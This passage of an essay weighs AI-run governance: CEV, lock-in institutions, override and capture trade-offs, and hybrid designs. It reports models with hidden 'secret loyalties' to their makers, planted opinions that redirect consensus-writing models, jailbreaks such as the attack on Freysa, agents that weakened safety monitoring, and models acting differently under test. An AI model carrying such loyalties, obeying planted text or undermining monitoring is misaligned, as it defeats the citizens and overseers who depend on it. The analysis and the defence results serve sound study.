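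LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* gives two main objections, that the system would be extremely hard to build and that human values may not converge. It adds that Yudkowsky considered the idea obsolete almost at once. Yudkowsky's essay shows a narrower change of mind. Within two days he had decided that his rules on how much agreement the AI needs might not belong in the starting design, because they could make that design too hard to replace. On convergence, he answers that if people's wishes are too chaotic, the attempt must fail visibly and safely, which requires the AI to recognise the disagreement rather than hide it.

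A harder problem is that citizens could not check whether the AI had worked out their wishes correctly. Yudkowsky writes that nobody should believe a politician who claims to follow Fred's true wishes while Fred protests. He makes an exception for the AI because its predictions could be far better than a politician's. But Fred could not tell an AI that had correctly worked out his deeper wishes from one that served its makers, because both would tell him that he would agree if he knew more.

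### An institution built to last

In *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that an institution run by advanced AI could keep to its original purpose for millions of years, and perhaps trillions. By advanced AI they mean systems that can do any mental work at least as well as people. They do not recommend building such an institution.

Past regimes changed because founders died, their successors wanted other things, soldiers refused orders or foreigners invaded. AI would offer a remedy for each:

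1. **Stored values.** The founders record what the institution is for, in as much detail as they like. The record could include whole minds, either AI systems or digital copies of human brains, for the institution to consult when something unexpected happens.
2. **Checked copies.** The institution keeps the record in many places and compares the copies. Suppose there are five, and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of an error at a given point between checks. A majority is wrong only if at least three fail together, and the chance of that is about 10 × 0.001³, or one in a hundred million. The institution then replaces the damaged copies.
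3. **Staff who do not drift.** The AI systems that do the work can be copies of a tested original. If one starts to behave differently, the others can detect the change and restore it.
4. **Enforcement.** AI police and soldiers watch for rivals and stop them. They do not retire, and nobody has to keep persuading them that the cause is just.

The institution would also need enough economic and military power at the start that no outsider could overthrow it.

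Someone who wanted to outlaw slavery or nuclear war permanently might welcome this, because it would be a much stronger commitment device than a central bank or a smart contract. But the arithmetic in the second step works only if the copies fail independently, and if the original is bad, all five copies will be bad too. Checking the copies protects the founders' values from decay but doesn't show whether those values were right.

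The plan uses the stored minds to deal with incomplete contracts. No text can anticipate everything that might happen in a million years, so the institution would ask the minds what the text meant. They would then have the right to decide everything the founders had left out, which would make choosing whom to store one of the most valuable political powers in history.

### Who would hold the five points

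| Point of control | Citizens' twins | DAO run by AI | Yudkowsky's AI | Institution built to last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the rules | Whoever drafts the bills | Whoever sets the criteria and weights | The first programmers | The founders |
| Supplying the inputs | Citizens, and the media their twins read | Anyone who submits a proposal | The AI's own study of people | The institution's own monitoring |
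| Running the system | Model suppliers | Whoever hosts the agents | The AI | AI copies that check one another |
| Amending it | Each citizen, by switching models | Whoever can change the contracts | Humanity's wishes, as the AI computes them | Nobody, or a procedure the founders fixed |
| Stopping or overriding it | Each citizen, by correcting a vote | Whoever can pause the contracts | The AI, or a human judge if the design includes one | Nobody outside it |

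Hidalgo's plan does best here because citizens themselves hold two of the points. Proposals farther to the right in the table leave people less able to amend or stop the system, and the choices made at the start matter more.

All four proposals also depend on whoever trains the AI. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, 2025) describes models with secret loyalties. Such a model appears to serve its users but, when the stakes are high enough, serves someone else, such as the head of the company that made it. If AI systems do most of a company's research, its head could arrange this with very few human accomplices. The model could then help train its successor and pass the loyalty on. Once ministries and armies had adopted these models, they would all be using agents secretly loyal to the same person.

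Nobody is known to have built a secret loyalty into an AI used by a government, but one would be hard to detect. If a model acted on its loyalty in one situation in ten million, 100,000 random tests would have about a 1% chance of finding it. Publishing the model would not be enough to expose the loyalty, since Terra's ledger was public and savers still missed the hidden rescue of 2021. Davidson and his co-authors recommend audits that look specifically for secret loyalties, and sharing access to the most powerful systems among several parties so that no one person can direct them.

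People without access to an AI's training can still try to influence what it reads. Gudiño-Rosero (2026), in *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, studied language models that read a group's written opinions and produce a statement of its consensus. He took opinions from a 2023 British experiment and added one hostile opinion to each group's set. Some of these gave the model an order, and others said agreement was impossible. Without defences, the planted opinion changed the statement's position in 57.9% of cases with one small model. Evenly divided groups were the most vulnerable. When the planted text argued in favour, 79% of the statements that should have been neutral expressed agreement instead. Orders worked better than emotional appeals or false statistics, so the models were treating a participant's words as instructions from the operator.

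He then added defences one at a time:

| Defence | Statements with the wrong position |
|---|---|
| None | 57.9% |
| A detector that deletes planted opinions | 47.7% |
| The detector, plus opinions in a standard format | 41.6% |
| Both, plus training the model to count each side before it writes | 20.2% |

The detector caught 99.3% of the planted opinions but removed only about a sixth of the errors, which suggests that much of the remaining error came from the model miscounting genuine opinions. The full set of defences also changed about 15% of statements when there was no attack. Gudiño-Rosero warns that attackers will study any published detector and write text that evades it. These were small models, and larger ones may do better, but a system that misreports a fifth of contested debates is not ready to represent a country's opinions.

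### The override dilemma

If a powerful system might be wrong, people want a way to overrule it. Whoever controls the override then controls the system, so anyone trying to take over the system will go after the override. Removing the override keeps them out, but it also leaves people unable to correct the system's mistakes.

Suppose a country lets an AI divide its hospital budget for fifty years, and there is a 40% chance that a serious mistake in the AI's goals emerges halfway through, such as counting lives saved but ignoring pain. The mistake would then waste €1 billion a year. If no one can override the AI, the waste continues for the remaining 25 years, so the expected loss is 0.4 × €25 billion, or €10 billion.

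An override lets parliament correct the mistake within a year, which cuts the expected loss to €0.4 billion. But suppose there is also a 20% chance that a corrupt group wins control of the override, again halfway through, and takes €3 billion a year. If it can use its position to stay in power, it takes €75 billion over the remaining years. If voters can remove it after four years, it takes €12 billion.

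| Design | Expected loss from mistakes | Expected loss from capture | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No override | €10 billion | None | €10 billion |
| Override that captors can keep | €0.4 billion | €15 billion | €15.4 billion |
| Override that voters can take back | €0.4 billion | €2.4 billion | €2.8 billion |

On these figures, the worst design is an override that captors can keep, and the best is one they can hold only temporarily. Whether people can recover an override after the wrong group captures it therefore matters more than whether the system has one. The first row also makes the design with no override look better than it is, because it assumes that nobody captured the system before it started. If its makers had built in a secret loyalty to themselves, no one could remove them.

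Advanced AI could make the good design harder to achieve. Davidson and his co-authors point out that people who seized power in the past needed the cooperation of many others, such as soldiers and officials, who could refuse. If AI systems did that work and obeyed whoever held the override, a group that lost an election might stay in power for twenty-five years instead of the four in the example.

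The other side of the dilemma also gets worse the longer an institution lasts. If each century has a 2% chance of revealing a serious mistake in the institution's values, the chance is 18% over a thousand years and 87% over ten thousand. An institution built to last millions of years with no override would almost certainly still be operating after people had abandoned the beliefs that justified it.

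Yudkowsky considered a very narrow override, in which a "Last Judge" chosen for tolerance and broad-mindedness would review the outcome the AI predicted and approve or veto it before the project began. Someone who controlled the judge could block the project but not redirect it, much as a DAO's guardian can cancel a payment but not make one. Yudkowsky doubted even this safeguard, since a judge from 1800 might well have vetoed the world of 2000. The veto also comes only once, so it doesn't protect against faults that appear later. Stopping the system is harmless only before people depend on it, because a group that could switch off pension payments, for example, could extort almost anything from a government.

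### Whether anyone should trust the AI yet

The dilemma would matter less if the AI made few mistakes and resisted capture by itself. In October 2026, ABC News reported that, according to OpenAI, some of the company's agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. The same month, the evaluation group METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of Anthropic's models causing a catastrophe through bad goals was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. In December, the UK AI Security Institute reported that an OpenAI model had broken into its hardest simulated company network at a typical cost of $168, though the network had no active defenders and a setup error had given the model extra access.

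METR's finding is the hardest to reconcile with proposals for AI to govern. A model able to run a country would be too capable for its limits to keep it safe, so the record of weaker versions would not be evidence of its safety. The institute's result matters because attacks that once took a skilled team are becoming cheap to carry out, and someone who breaks into the computers that run an AI government may not need to persuade the AI of anything. Defenders can use the same models to find and fix security flaws first, but a government would have to keep doing so for as long as it relied on the system.

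Supporters can reply that earlier automated institutions failed because code follows the letter of its instructions, whereas AI can follow their purpose. This is a real advantage, and it might have stopped The DAO's repeated payments. But following a purpose requires discretion, and discretion allows rules to be bent. Such a system would be like a very good official, without the commitment to fixed rules that made unstoppable code attractive.

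Supporters can also point out that an AI can be tested on ten thousand cases before it is appointed, which is impossible with a minister. Auditors can, for example, have it rerun thousands of old tenders with the bidders' names removed. For everyday bias, this is better than any check on a human official. It works less well against deliberate attack, because an attacker looks for a case the tests missed. The AI agent Freysa refused 481 messages but lost its fund to the 482nd. A model might also behave better when it can tell that it is being tested.

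The third reply is that early failures need not recur. The vending machine in Anthropic's office got much better within a year, and a snapshot one block earlier would have stopped the attack on Beanstalk. But somebody has to apply the fix to every system, and Neutron lost its money in a last-minute vote more than four years after the Beanstalk attack showed the danger.

The strongest reply is that human rule is corrupt too. An AI that makes some bad awards may still be an improvement on a ministry that sells most of them, and people who demand perfection from software while tolerating bribery are applying a double standard. But the two are usually not alternatives, because the officials whom an AI is supposed to replace commission it, supply its records and look after its servers. In Albania, prosecutors suspect the leaders of the agency that built the AI minister. A corrupt government that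 adopts AI remains corrupt and can now blame the system. The reply is much stronger for a government that is mostly honest at the top and wants to control thousands of officials below, as in Bihar.

### How far the earlier cases apply

The earlier cases apply well to twins and AI voters because these would have the same weak points as a DAO or a betting market. Anonymous people could feed them false information, a few suppliers would run them, and most users would not monitor them.

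The lessons from DAOs apply less well to a state with working courts. Many DAO attackers were anonymous and far away, and nobody could reverse a completed transfer. Authorities can find a company that cheats in a public tender, and a judge can annul its contract. The earlier programs also didn't understand what they were doing. An AI that does could refuse a corrupt order from its own operator, which a smart contract cannot do. Whether a given model would refuse depends on its training, and therefore on the people with access to that training.

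The earlier cases probably make an institution built to last look easier to correct than it would be. In each case, somebody outside the system had the power to act on it. Ethereum's users could adopt a new ledger, and those who disagreed could keep the old one. Cosmos's validators could halt their chain, and American courts could send Terra's founder to prison. A worldwide institution with its own AI police would have nobody outside it with that power.

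In all of those cases, too, people captured or exploited a machine, so the history of DAOs and tender portals provides little evidence of what would happen if a machine pursued its own goals and planned better than the people supervising it. The agents that weakened OpenAI's monitoring are a small sign that this question is no longer purely theoretical.

### Designs in between

Several designs give AI part of the work of governing, so most governments will not have to choose between a human minister and a machine that nobody can stop.

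| Design | Who has the last word | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Advice only | An official or a voter | People may follow the advice without thinking, or ignore it at no cost |
| Decisions open to appeal | A court or panel | Only people who know they lost can appeal |
| Rival models with human spot checks | A jury, in the cases it examines | The models may share a blind spot |
| An expiry date | Whoever votes on renewal | Renewal becomes automatic once nobody else can do the job |
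| Staged handover | Whoever approves the next stage | Attackers can wait for the last stage |

The safest way to start using AI in government is to have it give advice. Gudiño-Rosero built AI agents for individual Swiss lawmakers from their public records and had the agents of each party discuss an issue. The resulting statements covered a wider range of views than the parties' official communications, though mainly for parties of the left and centre. A citizen could use such a statement to see what a party's members disagree about. The agents rely on lawmakers' public records, so nobody has to compile a political profile of every voter. Gudiño-Rosero warns that an authoritarian government could use such profiles to monitor people. He also expects that citizens who trust AI twins of themselves may stop trying to understand what they are voting on. If that happened, the system would still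 be advisory in law, but citizens could no longer judge its advice.

Appeals are better at catching wrongful refusals than wrongful awards, because a refusal hurts a particular person who has reason to complain. A family that loses its food ration knows at once and can appeal, although it needs an answer within days. If an AI overpays for a road, each taxpayer loses only a few cents and has no reason to go to court. Losing bidders do have a reason, but someone can buy them off or frighten them, as prosecutors say happened in Albania.

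ForkLog's *Vitalik Buterin warns against naive AI governance in crypto* quotes Buterin, Ethereum's inventor, warning in September 2025 that if an AI hands out funds, "people WILL put a jailbreak plus 'gimme all the money'" wherever they can. A jailbreak is text that gets a model to ignore its instructions. Buterin instead proposed an open market in which anyone could enter a model. Anyone could also challenge a model's decision, and a human jury would then review that decision. The people who enter models would have a financial reason to expose one another's errors. He calls the general approach "info finance".

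The right to demand a check is important because random checks can easily miss a single large crooked award. Suppose a jury examines 2% of decisions at random. If a biased model makes 50 crooked awards, the chance of catching at least one is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. If it makes a single enormous one, the chance is 2%. When anyone can trigger a check, a rival or a journalist can direct the jury to the enormous one. The system also needs a small deposit to discourage frivolous challenges, and jurors with no stake in the answer, which Polymarket's anonymous voting could not guarantee. Comparing rival models will not reveal manipulation if the same planted sentence misleads all of them.

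With an expiry date, the AI loses its authority on a fixed day unless parliament votes to renew it, so anyone who has captured the system must win a public vote every few years to keep control. This works only if the AI's users can manage without it. If a ministry has dismissed everyone who knows how to run a tender, parliament will renew the system whatever its faults. A government could keep those skills by having officials decide a random tenth of cases themselves, which would also show how their results compare with the AI's.

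*QOC DAO* proposes handing over control in stages, which can reveal faults before the stakes rise. But if the AI controls €1 million now and will control €1 billion next year, an attacker with a trick that will work only once has no reason to use it yet. The same is true of a model with a secret loyalty. So although a clean record in the early stages is good evidence that the system is free of honest mistakes, it is weak evidence that the money is safe from theft. A permanent limit on the size of any single payment, in place from the first stage, would therefore be useful.

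These designs combine well for grants and tenders, where the sums are limited and a court can undo most errors. Rival models could rank the bids, and losing bidders or outsiders could call for a jury. The arrangement could lapse after four years. The designs are much less useful for an AI that commands police or soldiers, because a jury's verdict or an expiry date works only if somebody can make the AI comply.
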